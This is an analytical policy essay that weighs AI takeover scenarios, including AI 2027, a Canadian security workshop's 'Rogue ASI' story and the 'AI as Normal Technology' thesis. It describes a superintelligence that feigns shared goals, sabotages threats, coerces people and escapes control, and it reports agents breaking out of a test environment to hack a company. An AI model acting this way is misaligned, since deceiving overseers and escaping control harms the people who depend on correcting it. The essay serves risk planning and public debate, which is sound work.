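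They reached the new dates by several methods. Extending the growth in staff's self-reported productivity gives mid-2028. Their main model gives a median of February 2027 when they keep only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate. That earliest date deserves the least confidence, because it relies on a small share of the simulated futures from a model that had just failed badly, and the team hasn't worked out why it failed. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who also expects rapid progress, thought the update went too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and advised against any plan that works only if the crucial events happen that year, or only if they don't.

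The best evidence for slower progress comes from work inside other companies. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that tests favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real research is messy. He reports on how long a task OpenAI's systems could complete with 80% success in the company's own research. That length grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart would predict. He used little or no Anthropic data because the company hasn't released comparable figures.

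Naam and METR could both be right. A company can speed up its research by giving AI thousands of short tasks while people decide what to do next, which is roughly what METR saw at Anthropic. Replacing those people would require AI to handle long, poorly defined projects. Naam's evidence therefore does little to disprove the acceleration METR measured, but it is a good reason to doubt that full automation will follow within months.

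Sceptics have made dated claims too. One critic's *My AI Predictions for 2027* predicted that AI would still not be "meaningfully self-improving" at the end of that year. If METR is right, that prediction already looked doubtful more than a year before then. The critic also predicted that nothing particularly scary would happen, which is harder to grade.

### Why progress on pace does not confirm the takeover

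*AI 2027* has two endings that share the same opening. Evidence about revenue, test scores or research speed can therefore show whether the world is approaching the point where they diverge, but not which ending would follow. Suppose a planner thinks there is a 30% chance of reaching that point soon, and a one-in-three chance of takeover from there. The chance of takeover by this route is then 10%. If faster progress raises the first figure to 60%, the chance of takeover doubles to 20%. The planner has good reason to worry more, but no new evidence about the one-in-three estimate.

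The story's misalignment predictions have had a much weaker test than its technical ones. The team graded its description of how companies train models to follow a Spec as accurate, but conceded that this was an easy prediction and already true at publication. The 2025 grading does not test whether a more capable system would hide its goals and act on them.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also shows why claims about speed and claims about takeover need different evidence. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of July 2026 was low, though it found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

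The slowdown ending is easier to reach if the leading company has time to spare, but some evidence suggests it might not. Qubit reports that Kokotajlo once polled about 100 people, around 40 of them from leading AI companies. They typically expected a company that had fully automated its research to be three months ahead, and to give up only a third of that lead for safety. A month would be little time to retrain and recheck a superhuman system. The company might have even less with the 0–2 month lead that the team observed in 2025, unless governments made its competitors slow down too.

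### Officials and the plan for 2040

Vice President J. D. Vance said in 2025 that he had read AI 2027 and that its subject worried him, according to tportal's *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'* (2026). This shows that a senior official paid attention, but it isn't evidence that the government committed staff or money to the possibility of a takeover.

Attention of this kind can fade when the forecast dates move. After Kokotajlo said in November 2025 that his timelines had lengthened, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, reacted angrily, according to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* (2025), Marcus called the scenario "a work of fiction", conceivable but very unlikely to unfold as described. He also complained that it served as marketing for AI companies by making AGI seem imminent.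 Marcus was right that the exact story was improbable, as its writers accepted. But he also said that AGI was not coming in 2027, with more confidence than the evidence allowed, and within a year the forecasters had brought their dates forward again. An official who stopped planning for the risk in November 2025 because of the new dates would then have had to resume.

In July 2026 the team published *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), a scenario describing what they think governments should do. They say explicitly that they are not predicting it. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China agree to delay it until 2040 so that researchers have time to make it safe. The plan would also require companies to give the public access to advanced models that they now keep for internal use. Kokotajlo told the Washington Post that the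 companies wouldn't like this. He expects an American president to panic about AI at some point, and wants the plan to be familiar by then.

*AI 2040* is closer to a planning case than *AI 2027*, because it contains measures a government could prepare. But it assumes that governments have until about 2030 to act. Four months after publishing it, the team was forecasting a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and calling for an immediate industry-wide pause, to be followed by the international agreement.

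## A Canadian security workshop and the argument for planning for takeover

On 26 March 2025, shortly before *AI 2027* came out, about 30 people spent a day in Ottawa discussing what advanced AI could mean for national security. They included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from AI companies. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, hosted the workshop with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister and cabinet. The Office's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Inventory* (2023) had warned that unexpected leaps in capability could bring "strategic surprise".

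*AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) summarises the workshop and concludes that governments must prepare for a full range of futures, including one in which somebody builds AGI or superintelligence within five years. Policy Horizons staff led two of the discussion groups, but the paper's scenarios include an AI takeover, unlike the four worlds that Policy Horizons published.

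### Thirty combinations and five stories

The scenarios come from a background paper that participants received beforehand. It combines three uncertainties about 2030:

- **Capability.** Progress stalls, reaches a plateau, continues fast, accelerates to AGI, or grows exponentially to artificial superintelligence (ASI).
- **Controllability.** People can reliably control AI systems, or they can't.
- **Leading developers.** There are many at the frontier, two, or only one.

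Five capability paths, two levels of control and three options for the number of developers give 30 combinations, which Cass-Beggs and da Mota turned into five stories.

| Scenario | Best AI systems in 2030 | Under control? | Leading developers | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Slightly better than in 2026 | Yes | Many | Misuse by criminals, terrorists and hostile states |
| Precarious Precipice | Better than people at many computer tasks, but short of AGI | Mostly | Many | Job loss, accidents and gradual disempowerment |
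| Hypercompetition | Superintelligence | Yes | Two or more | War between the powers that control it |
| Hyperpower | Superintelligence | Yes | One | Global tyranny |
| Rogue ASI | Superintelligence | No | One or more | Human disempowerment or extinction |

Their main rule was to prefer extreme futures, which are harder to handle and which they thought planners usually neglect. They treated the plateau and fast paths as interchangeable, which left 24 combinations. They then dropped the AGI path, leaving 18, and the uncontrollable versions of the weaker systems, leaving 12. The five stories cover eight of those 12, because "Rogue ASI" allows any number of developers and "Hypercompetition" allows two or many.

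The selection of futures therefore does not indicate how likely each one is. Three of the five contain superintelligence by 2030 because the rule favoured such futures. Cass-Beggs and da Mota consider a stall unlikely and human control of superintelligence "highly unlikely" if it arrives soon, yet three of their futures depend on either a stall or human control. They included controllable superintelligence because some companies and policymakers are aiming for it.

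Some evidence supports the claim that planners neglect takeover. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), a survey of American national security professionals, 72% ranked misuse by adversaries among the top three threats, and automated disinformation came next. Low attention to takeover could mean that respondents overlook it or that they have considered it and find it less pressing. Still, the institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that a majority of respondents thought the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe was at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI.

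Two of the cuts are questionable. Cass-Beggs and da Mota dropped AGI because a company could run many copies of a human-level system at high speed and soon reach superintelligence. But the *AI 2027* team thought this could plausibly take as long as five years, and a government would need a plan for those years. Dropping weak but uncontrollable systems also leaves officials who doubt superintelligence is near with no story about AI that resists control, as in the British set. "Precarious Precipice" mentions agents with unpredictable goals, but only as one risk among many.

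The omission may have affected how others understood the risk. The Network for Strategic Analysis (2026), a Canadian research network that cites the workshop, argues that of four main AI risks, only loss of control requires AI beyond human level. A permanent takeover by superintelligence does require it, but less capable agents can still escape their operators' control for an hour or a week.

### How people lose control in "Rogue ASI"

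In the final scenario, some cautious companies build safer systems, but reckless competitors overtake them. One or more superintelligent systems acquire goals that conflict with human interests and learn to get around the controls.

At first a rogue system still needs people to act for it in the physical world, so it hires, threatens or persuades them. It pretends to share human goals and helps to develop useful technology while sabotaging anything that could threaten it. It also tries to stop people from creating rival systems, partly by convincing them that the rivals would be misaligned. Once it has robot factories that can build more robot factories, it no longer needs human help and kills or disempowers humanity, perhaps with new biological weapons or swarms of drones.

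The story has fewer dates and technical details than *AI 2027*, which makes it less improbable but harder to check. Only the race between companies and some early signs of deception would be visible before superintelligence exists. Cass-Beggs and da Mota believe it is probably too late to stop the system by the time it can outthink humanity.

### What the participants said

Participants spoke on condition that nobody would attribute their remarks to them. The report's appendix records no votes, so it shows which views came up but not how common they were.

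The group that discussed "Rogue ASI" expected events to move faster than governments could make decisions. Many participants suspected that even extensive planning might fail, because people may be unable to imagine what a superintelligence would do. The group discussed destroying the world's electronics with electromagnetic pulses, but recognised that this would cause mass starvation. Some participants suggested negotiating with the system. The group recommended preparing a response, researching ways to control AI and, above all, avoiding the scenario through international agreements.

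Others were less convinced that a superintelligence would be unbeatable. In the closing session, several proposed looking for its weaknesses rather than assuming it would be better at everything. The authors' doubts about stopping a rogue system would matter much less if it still depended on, say, a power supply that people could cut.

Participants also disagreed about international agreements. One compared the situation to nuclear deterrence and said that "mutual disarmament will not happen", which conflicts with the report's main answer to rogue superintelligence. Another observed that the riskiest scenarios were those in which the fewest people held superintelligence. Spreading control more widely might prevent tyranny, but it would also increase the number of developers who could lose control of a system.

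The "Hyperpower" groups considered the same technology under American and Chinese control. The group considering Chinese control identified no benefits, and some participants called that outcome "the worst thing that could possibly happen". The group considering American control disagreed about the benefits. Some members thought superintelligence might solve every problem, while others replied that many problems persist for lack of political will rather than good ideas. The group also feared that an adversary might launch a nuclear strike before the American lead grew too large.

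Even a workshop on security discussed jobs and trust. The "Precarious Precipice" group expected distrust of information and large job losses to weaken social cohesion just as AI made it easier for individuals to do serious harm. It also worried that people would forget how to do work by hand once they had automated it, and so couldn't take over from a failing system.

### Why a 5% chance might be enough

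Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that even if the chance of AGI or superintelligence were only 5%, it would be irresponsible for governments to have no plan, because the consequences could be so large. They use a deliberately low figure for the sake of argument, and they don't claim that superintelligence is likely within five years. The 5% refers to the technology arriving, not to anyone losing control of it.

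The argument needs a second probability, the chance of losing control if superintelligence arrives. Suppose this is 10%. The chance of both is then 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or 0.5%, which is one in 200. Compare that with an economic shock that has a 40% chance of happening and would cost 5% of a year's GDP. The expected loss from the shock is 0.40 × 5% = 2% of a year's GDP. If takeover costs L years of GDP, the two expected losses are equal when

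0.005 × L = 0.02, so L = 4.

In these illustrative figures, the economic shock is 80 times as likely as a permanent takeover. The takeover is still the larger expected loss for a planner who thinks it would be worse than losing four years' GDP.

Four years of GDP is a low estimate of the harm from a takeover that kills people. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses the value of about $10 million per life that American agencies apply to safety rules. American GDP per person is around $85,000, so one life is worth about 118 years of it, and the death of the whole population would cost about 118 years of national GDP. The expected loss from takeover would reach the four-year threshold even if only about one takeover in 30 ended in extinction and the rest caused no loss. This calculation counts only people already alive.

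How much a government should spend also depends on whether the spending would help. Jones assumes that half of the extinction risk is avoidable, and that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. For a 0.5% risk that comes due in ten years, his model recommends spending 8.3% of GDP every year until then. (His risk includes extinction through malicious use as well as through rogue AI.)

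The recommendation depends heavily on those assumptions. When Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values, the best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, but it was zero in 33% of them. By his approximate test, spending is worthwhile if the product of three numbers exceeds 1: the share of avoidable risk that a year's GDP would remove, the number of years available, and what people would pay to eliminate the avoidable risk, measured in years of GDP. With a 1% risk the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, but with a 0.1% risk it is 0.3, so the best amount is zero. Nobody has measured how much risk a given amount of safety spending removes, so the case for spending several per cent of GDP is much weaker than the case for taking the risk seriously.

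### Unknown odds and enormous losses

Nobody knows the chance of losing control of a superintelligence. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected in September 2026 that a 10% chance of extinction is "not a mathematical result" (CityNews, *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world*, 2026). He was right that such figures are judgements, including the 10% in the worked example. A planner can still work out how much the figure would have to change to alter the decision. The table keeps the chance of superintelligence at 5% and the economic shock the same.

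| Chance of losing control, if superintelligence arrives | Chance of takeover | Cost at which takeover matches the economic shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | 40 years' GDP |
| 10% | 0.5% | 4 years' GDP |
| 50% | 2.5% | About 10 months' GDP |
| 90% | 4.5% | About 5 months' GDP |

Cass-Beggs and da Mota would presumably choose one of the lower rows, because they think humans are unlikely to control superintelligence. A sceptic might choose 1%, and the expected loss from extinction would still be far above the 40-year threshold. To reverse the comparison, the sceptic would need a conditional probability below about 0.3%, a much lower chance of superintelligence, or good reason to think that people would survive a takeover in reasonable comfort.

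Such calculations can be very fragile when the probabilities are tiny. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) examines the American judge Richard Posner's calculation for a particle collider that some people feared might destroy the Earth. Posner put the research benefits at $2.1 billion, the costs at $1.7 billion, the chance of catastrophe at one in a million over ten years, and the cost of extinction at $500 trillion after discounting. The expected loss from catastrophe is $500 million, which gives the collider a net loss of $100 million. Halving the chance of catastrophe would give it a net benefit of $150 million, although nobody could tell one in a million from one in two million. *The Black Hole Case* also notes that Posner had chosen his figure for the yearly benefits arbitrarily.

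The worry that a large enough loss will justify almost anything is most serious if extinction counts as infinitely bad. Any extinction scenario with a probability above zero would then outweigh hospitals, schools and defence, and there would be no way to choose between two such scenarios. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* accepts that no sensible conclusion is possible without weighing the benefits of taking a risk as well as the harm it could do.

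Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, show how much depends on the way people value those benefits. They imagine a planner choosing between ordinary growth of 1.75% a year and an AI takeover that raises growth to, say, 30% but might kill everyone immediately. The answer turns on θ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With a discount rate of 3%, the planner would accept the following risks:

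- If θ is 1.5, up to 0.28%. (One passage in the paper misprints this as 0.0028%.)
- If θ is 1, up to about 45%.
- If θ is 0.7, any risk short of certain extinction, because the benefits of endless rapid growth add up to infinity.

The last result has the same problem in reverse, because an infinite benefit justifies almost certain death. Growiec and Prettner prefer values of θ above 1, which fit most evidence on individual behaviour and cap the value of growth. A 10% chance of losing control would be about 36 times the acceptable level on the first calibration, but acceptable on the second. People who agree on the odds could therefore disagree about whether to build superintelligence.

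The argument for planning doesn't depend on assuming infinite losses. With Jones's value of life, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction has an expected cost of about $3.4 million for a country of 340 million people, too little to dominate a national budget. A 5% chance of superintelligence isn't tiny. Even a chance of one in 200 is 5,000 times Posner's figure for the collider, and governments routinely prepare for less likely events.

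Expressing both losses in GDP also hides the fact that an economy can usually recover from a recession and the government can learn from its mistakes, while nobody would get a second attempt after a permanent takeover. This is a reason to start preparing before the evidence is conclusive, especially with measures that take years to organise. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, add that national security leaders rarely choose their crises. George W. Bush, for example, planned to reduce America's global commitments before the attacks of September 11.

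### Cheap preparation and a costly ban

The argument is persuasive for measures that cost little. Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend incident reporting, whistleblower protection, emergency protocols and knowledge archives that would survive an internet shutdown. Officials can also rehearse. Predd and colleagues ran four sessions of an exercise in which a simulated American cabinet committee had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

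Many of these measures would be useful even if superintelligence never arrived. One workshop participant compared them to wheelchair ramps, which also help people with prams. A hospital that can work from paper records for a week is better prepared for a rogue AI system, ransomware or a long power cut.

Canada's annual GDP is roughly $3 trillion in Canadian dollars, so a 0.5% chance of losing four years' GDP is an expected loss of about $60 billion. CityNews reports that the national AI strategy gave the country's AI Safety Institute $50 million, which would be worth spending if it reduced that expected loss by about one part in 1,200. Canada and Germany have also promised up to $300 million for LawZero, AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's non-profit, which is trying to develop AI that is safe from the outset. But Canada's Artificial Intelligence Minister, Evan Solomon, avoided saying whether AI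 poses an existential risk. The country's 13-page national security strategy lists frontier AI as a challenge but offers little detailed guidance, according to BetaKit's *Canada's new national security strategy puts tech front and centre*.

Cheap preparations such as archives, paper records and drills help most when people lose control briefly and then recover, but the huge loss in the expected-loss argument comes from a takeover that they can't reverse. If Cass-Beggs and da Mota are right that a mature rogue superintelligence would be unstoppable, paper records won't help much against it. Emergency plans could still prevent the worst outcome if they helped people stop the system early, for example by isolating its data centre before it copied itself elsewhere.

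That is why the report also wants governments to stop anyone in the world from developing AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process finds the risk tolerable. Cass-Beggs and da Mota distinguish "no regrets" policies, which would help in most scenarios, from "necessary bets", which address particular ones. They want governments to start on both as soon as possible, and describe the downsides of acting now as relatively modest. That is fair for drills and early diplomacy, but not for a worldwide ban, which would require inspections, penalties and the cooperation of rival powers, and could delay new medicines and economic growth.

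The authors think a world that deliberately stopped short of AGI could still be highly prosperous, because businesses would have years of benefits to gain from less dangerous systems. But the ban would cover AGI "appropriately defined", and a narrow definition might let a dangerous system through, while a broad one might outlaw software that companies already rely on. An international body strong enough to enforce the ban could also lead to the tyranny in "Hyperpower", a danger the authors recognise when they discuss putting superintelligence under international control.

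Canada can't impose a ban alone. In BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*, an unnamed policy adviser says that if Prime Minister Mark Carney called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen". The adviser wants a coalition of middle powers. *International Coalition on Superintelligence Risks*, the description of an event that builds on the CIGI report, also calls for one. A coalition would have more influence than Canada, but the leading developers are in the United States and China. President Trump vehemently opposed the AI companies' own calls for action in September 2026.

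## AI as Normal Technology and the argument against

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose most limits on who can build powerful AI, and a worldwide ban on AGI would be about the most sweeping such limit. They give their reasons in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in charge.

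Narayanan and Kapoor present the future in "AI as Normal Technology" as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. It still works as a scenario because they explain what slows AI down, what work people would do once AI is advanced, and what evidence would count against their view.

### Four stages from laboratory to daily life

The central claim of "AI as Normal Technology" is that AI changes society only when people use it, which may be long after researchers invent it. Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the essay, has given a talk on it with an example for each stage from invention to use.

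| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| **Invention** of new methods | Large language models | Limited computing power, and researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| **Innovation**, which turns methods into products | An AI code editor | Errors that appear only in real use |
| **Early adoption** | People making simple apps with AI | Old habits and ways of working |
| **Adaptation** by society as a whole | Software tailored to each person | Reorganising firms, retraining staff and changing laws |

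Safety checks slow adoption most where mistakes can do serious harm. Epic, which makes hospital software, built a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help to detect it early.

In other fields, organisations themselves are slow to change. Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had still not shown up in the productivity statistics. Factories gained little from it until their owners rebuilt them around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against counting users without also measuring how much they use a product. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

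The AI Futures Project replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that people can use AI before their institutions adopt it. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals. The figure doesn't show how often they used it, but it suggests that staff can be less cautious than their hospital.

### Supervising machines for a living

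Narayanan and Kapoor describe a future in which AI is far more capable than it was in 2025 and people still have jobs, but more and more of their work consists of controlling AI. Factory work changed in a similar way when people who had made things by hand began to monitor and repair machines.

"AI as Normal Technology" opposes having a person approve every action an AI system takes, because that person would soon approve actions without checking them, or a competitor would operate without an approver. It favors audits, live monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system at a preset limit, and "least privilege", giving a system access only to what its task requires.

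Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Greater capability could bring AI systems more power, which could lead to loss of control. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that very capable systems will become powerful, so they focus on giving those systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable systems from gaining power.

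Controlling AI is much easier if people using AI can keep up with AI acting alone. "AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. In persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI beat professional canvassers at raising money for charity. This is some evidence against the second prediction, but it doesn't refute it, because many people give to charity willingly.

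Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to be the main thing keeping people in control of AI, because badly controlled AI would make too many errors to be worth buying. Kulveit and colleagues, in their account of gradual disempowerment, expect competition to weaken that control. Both could be right about different businesses. A bank that loses money whenever its software makes a mistake has good reason to supervise it, but a company whose software is usually right may find that supervision costs more than it saves.

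### Adoption, revenue and capability in 2026

The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). The share will reach 50% in a little under five years if it keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, or in a little under three if it keeps growing at the same percentage rate. Adoption at either pace would be quick compared with that of electricity, but it does not look like a sudden transformation.

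The wider economy also looked fairly normal in the first half of 2026. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan quote the writer Derek Thompson, who observed that American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to AI.

The developers' revenue has grown much faster. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from about $20 billion in 2025 to more than $40 billion by August 2026, according to The Business Times. Reuters, citing one source, put Anthropic's above $65 billion at the end of July. The number of American firms using AI grew by only about a fifth over eight months, so existing customers are probably spending a lot more, although consumers and foreign firms account for some of the revenue growth. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend measuring adoption by intensity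 of use, which has probably grown faster than the share of firms using AI.

Capability has also grown quickly, and METR's best guess was that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed. This doesn't contradict the essay, whose argument for slow economic effects allows for fast invention. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people and interest in the essay surged, Narayanan and Kapoor told new readers they might have misunderstood it. But if neither fast nor slow invention counts against the thesis, planners who want to test it have to watch how much people use AI, and for what.

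### Risks that arise before release

Narayanan and Kapoor believe that both the benefits and the risks of AI come mainly from deployment. This is clearly right about unemployment, since a model that nobody uses can't replace any workers. The claim is much less convincing about loss of control. An AI company can put a new model to work on its own research as soon as training ends, without finding a customer or waiting for a regulator, so almost nothing separates invention from adoption in that case.

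"AI as Normal Technology" argues that a system would have to prove itself on less important tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before it controlled anything important. But this assumes that a system has only the powers people have given it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents got out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, though nobody had granted them that access.

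A system with a hidden goal, like Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, could also behave well enough to pass those early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor call this kind of deception "a mere engineering problem" and point out that developers can examine a system's internal workings and use other AI systems to catch it. These methods help only if they improve as fast as the deception does.

In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged that the argument from slow adoption has a limit, because criminals and terrorists can do harm without going through the slow process by which organisations adopt AI. The same is true of an AI system that has escaped. Slow adoption would still limit the damage, because AI would run fewer banks and power stations, but the escaped system could still break into the ordinary software that the others use.

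The essay also leaves out military AI, because it involves classified capabilities and different pressures. This may not matter to a health ministry, but a defence ministry can't rely on the essay's account of slow adoption when its rivals might secretly hand decisions over to AI.

### When nobody knows the odds

Narayanan and Kapoor don't want governments to organise AI policy around the risk of takeover, partly because they think nobody can estimate its probability well enough. Car insurers can count past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules of the game. Forecasters of AI takeover can do neither, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. The effects of policies are just as uncertain, and it may be unclear whether a restriction would reduce the risk or increase it.

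"AI as Normal Technology" also argues that the state in a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a strong objection to banning research because someone estimates a 10% risk, but a much weaker one to drills or incident reporting, which hardly restrict anyone. People who fear takeover can also use the objection against companies that build dangerous systems, because these companies impose a risk on members of the public who never agreed to it.

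The argument about probabilities also applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's own scenario. If slow adoption is the median outcome, there is about a 50% chance that adoption will be at least that slow, which is a probability judgement even if they don't state a number. They also treat electricity and the internet as similar enough to AI to predict its adoption, but deny that any past cases are similar enough to predict its dangers. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) objects that AI is far less knowable than either technology. If so, they are also weaker precedents for slow adoption.

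Narayanan and Kapoor describe catastrophic misalignment as a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research might settle the question. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. But astronomers took those measurements in response to the 2% estimate, and they had seven years to do so. The comparison supports spending on misalignment research, but it is less reassuring about waiting for the results, because a deceptive system might not reveal its goals until it was too late to stop it.

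Not knowing the probability of an AI takeover is no reason to ignore the risk, but the risk doesn't justify every measure that might prevent one. A driver who doesn't know the odds of a puncture still carries a spare tyre, because the tyre is cheap and being stranded is unpleasant, but would need much better evidence to hire a second car to follow behind.

Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept the case for precautions with few downsides. They want governments to prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind those policies prove wrong. A planner who follows this advice doesn't have to commit to one view of what AI will become. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks*, for example, examines global security both as if AI were a normal technology and as if it could become an autonomous power.

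### Measures that concentrate power

Narayanan and Kapoor's second objection is that preventing takeover could create other dangers. They use "nonproliferation" for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences for developers or bans on open models. These policies would leave fewer companies in control, and a flaw in one model could then affect every product built on it. Similarly, worms could spread widely in the 2000s because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows.

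Restrictions may also have to become harsher over time. Governments can enforce limits on nuclear weapons partly because enriched uranium is hard to get, but the main techniques for building AI are widely known. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that nonproliferation would delay the spread of a dangerous capability by a few months at most. Governments that wanted a longer delay would have to restrict open models, then perhaps public access to closed ones, and eventually what researchers may publish.

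Other planners share the concern about concentrated power, which appears in both the hopeful ending of *AI 2027* and the Ottawa workshop's "Hyperpower" scenario. But power may not spread widely even if the technology is left unrestricted. GO-Science doesn't assume any new licensing system, yet it expects the market for the most advanced AI to remain highly concentrated.

Prevention could also support resilience, even if it only delayed attacks by a few months. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. For example, a hospital that learns in March about an attack that will be widely available in June has three months to fix its software.

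### Resilience and harm that cannot be undone

Resilience is the ability to absorb a shock and keep working. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend it as the main defence against catastrophic AI risks, because it helps whether the cause is a criminal, a faulty update or a misaligned system. They sort the measures into four groups, three of which should be useful in any future. Measures in those three groups include early warning systems, a healthy free press, more technical expertise in government, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The report on the Ottawa workshop also recommended the last two, although it treated superintelligence as a far more serious threat than Narayanan and Kapoor do.

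The history of cybersecurity is somewhat encouraging. For years, software tools have found far more vulnerabilities than any person could. Anyone could download these tools, but they have been used mainly for defense because defenders have better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier changes were painful, and that teenagers once brought down leading e-commerce sites. They expect AI-assisted attacks to pose a real risk to schools, hospitals and power grids.

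*AI as Normal Technology* also explains why governments have neglected resilience. A president can restrict a handful of AI companies by executive order, whereas resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies. This difficulty is a serious weakness in the paper's proposal. The paper judges nonproliferation by how well governments could enforce it, so resilience should be judged by how well governments would deliver it. One way to win support may be to present resilience as good for competitiveness, as Jackson (2026) does for American AI strategy in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*.

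Recovery is impossible after human extinction or a permanent takeover. Resilience could still help before that point, because Narayanan and Kapoor count measures that stop a shock from causing harm as resilience, such as hardening power grids or screening orders for synthetic DNA. If AI systems escaped control 50 times, and each escape independently had a 1% chance of becoming irreversible, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

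| | 50 escapes | 25 escapes |
|---|---|---|
| **Each has a 1% chance of becoming irreversible** | 39% | 22% |
| **Each has a 0.2% chance of becoming irreversible** | 10% | 5% |

Lower rows of the table show more resilience, and columns further to the right show more success at preventing escapes. In this example resilience reduces the danger more, but only because it is assumed to remove four-fifths of the danger from each escape. It might remove almost none if the system were capable enough to defeat every defence, and preventing the escape would then be the only measure that worked.

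The fourth group of measures in the essay is the most troublesome. It includes promoting competition and releasing open models, which Narayanan and Kapoor say would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing these measures cautiously while staying ready to change course. But nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, so such releases fail Narayanan and Kapoor's own test that a policy should do no harm if its assumptions are wrong.

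Restrictions can also be hard to remove, and Kapoor and Narayanan fear a permanent expansion of government power. Their own example is more hopeful. The American government once restricted encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some, but the courts and later administrations rolled the restrictions back.

### The common ground with AI 2027

On 12 November 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in the magazine Asterisk, with co-authors including Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the *AI 2027* team. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini brought the two sides together and wrote the first draft. The group had looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and was surprised to find hardly any.

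The statement lists 11 points of agreement, many of which depend on the idea of "strong AGI". This means AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and cooperate at least as well as the best people, and can do almost everything they do, but faster and more cheaply. Both sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology until strong AGI arrived, and that strong AGI developed and deployed within ten years would not be normal. Kapoor and Narayanan accepted that their view would then have failed or stopped being useful. They doubted that this would happen, because they thought such a system would need long experience of the real world and couldn't emerge from a laboratory.

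Both sides also agreed that alignment is unsolved and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They opposed giving current systems autonomous control of nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions, and supported independent audits. They thought rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic. Kapoor and Narayanan's agreement on this last point is hard to reconcile with their essay's claim that the speed of progress in methods was not directly relevant to AI's impacts. If secret progress can be catastrophic, governments need to know what happens inside laboratories as well as how customers use their products.

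They still disagreed about what to do if AI becomes superhuman. The *AI 2027* team thought solving alignment would then be essential, because other methods of controlling AI would fail. Kapoor and Narayanan had more confidence in those other methods.

The two sides may no longer agree about the next few years. Everyone involved had thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that the world would look much the same at the start of that year. Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2030, and Lifland's was 2035. A year later, they and their team expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

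According to the statement, AI would also be unable to work alone for long periods before strong AGI. In May 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues examined Google's claim that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from one prompt for $916.92. The "single prompt" was thousands of lines long, and Google had released neither the prompt nor the code. Even so, they thought the experiment added to "mounting evidence" that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

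### What the incidents of 2026 changed

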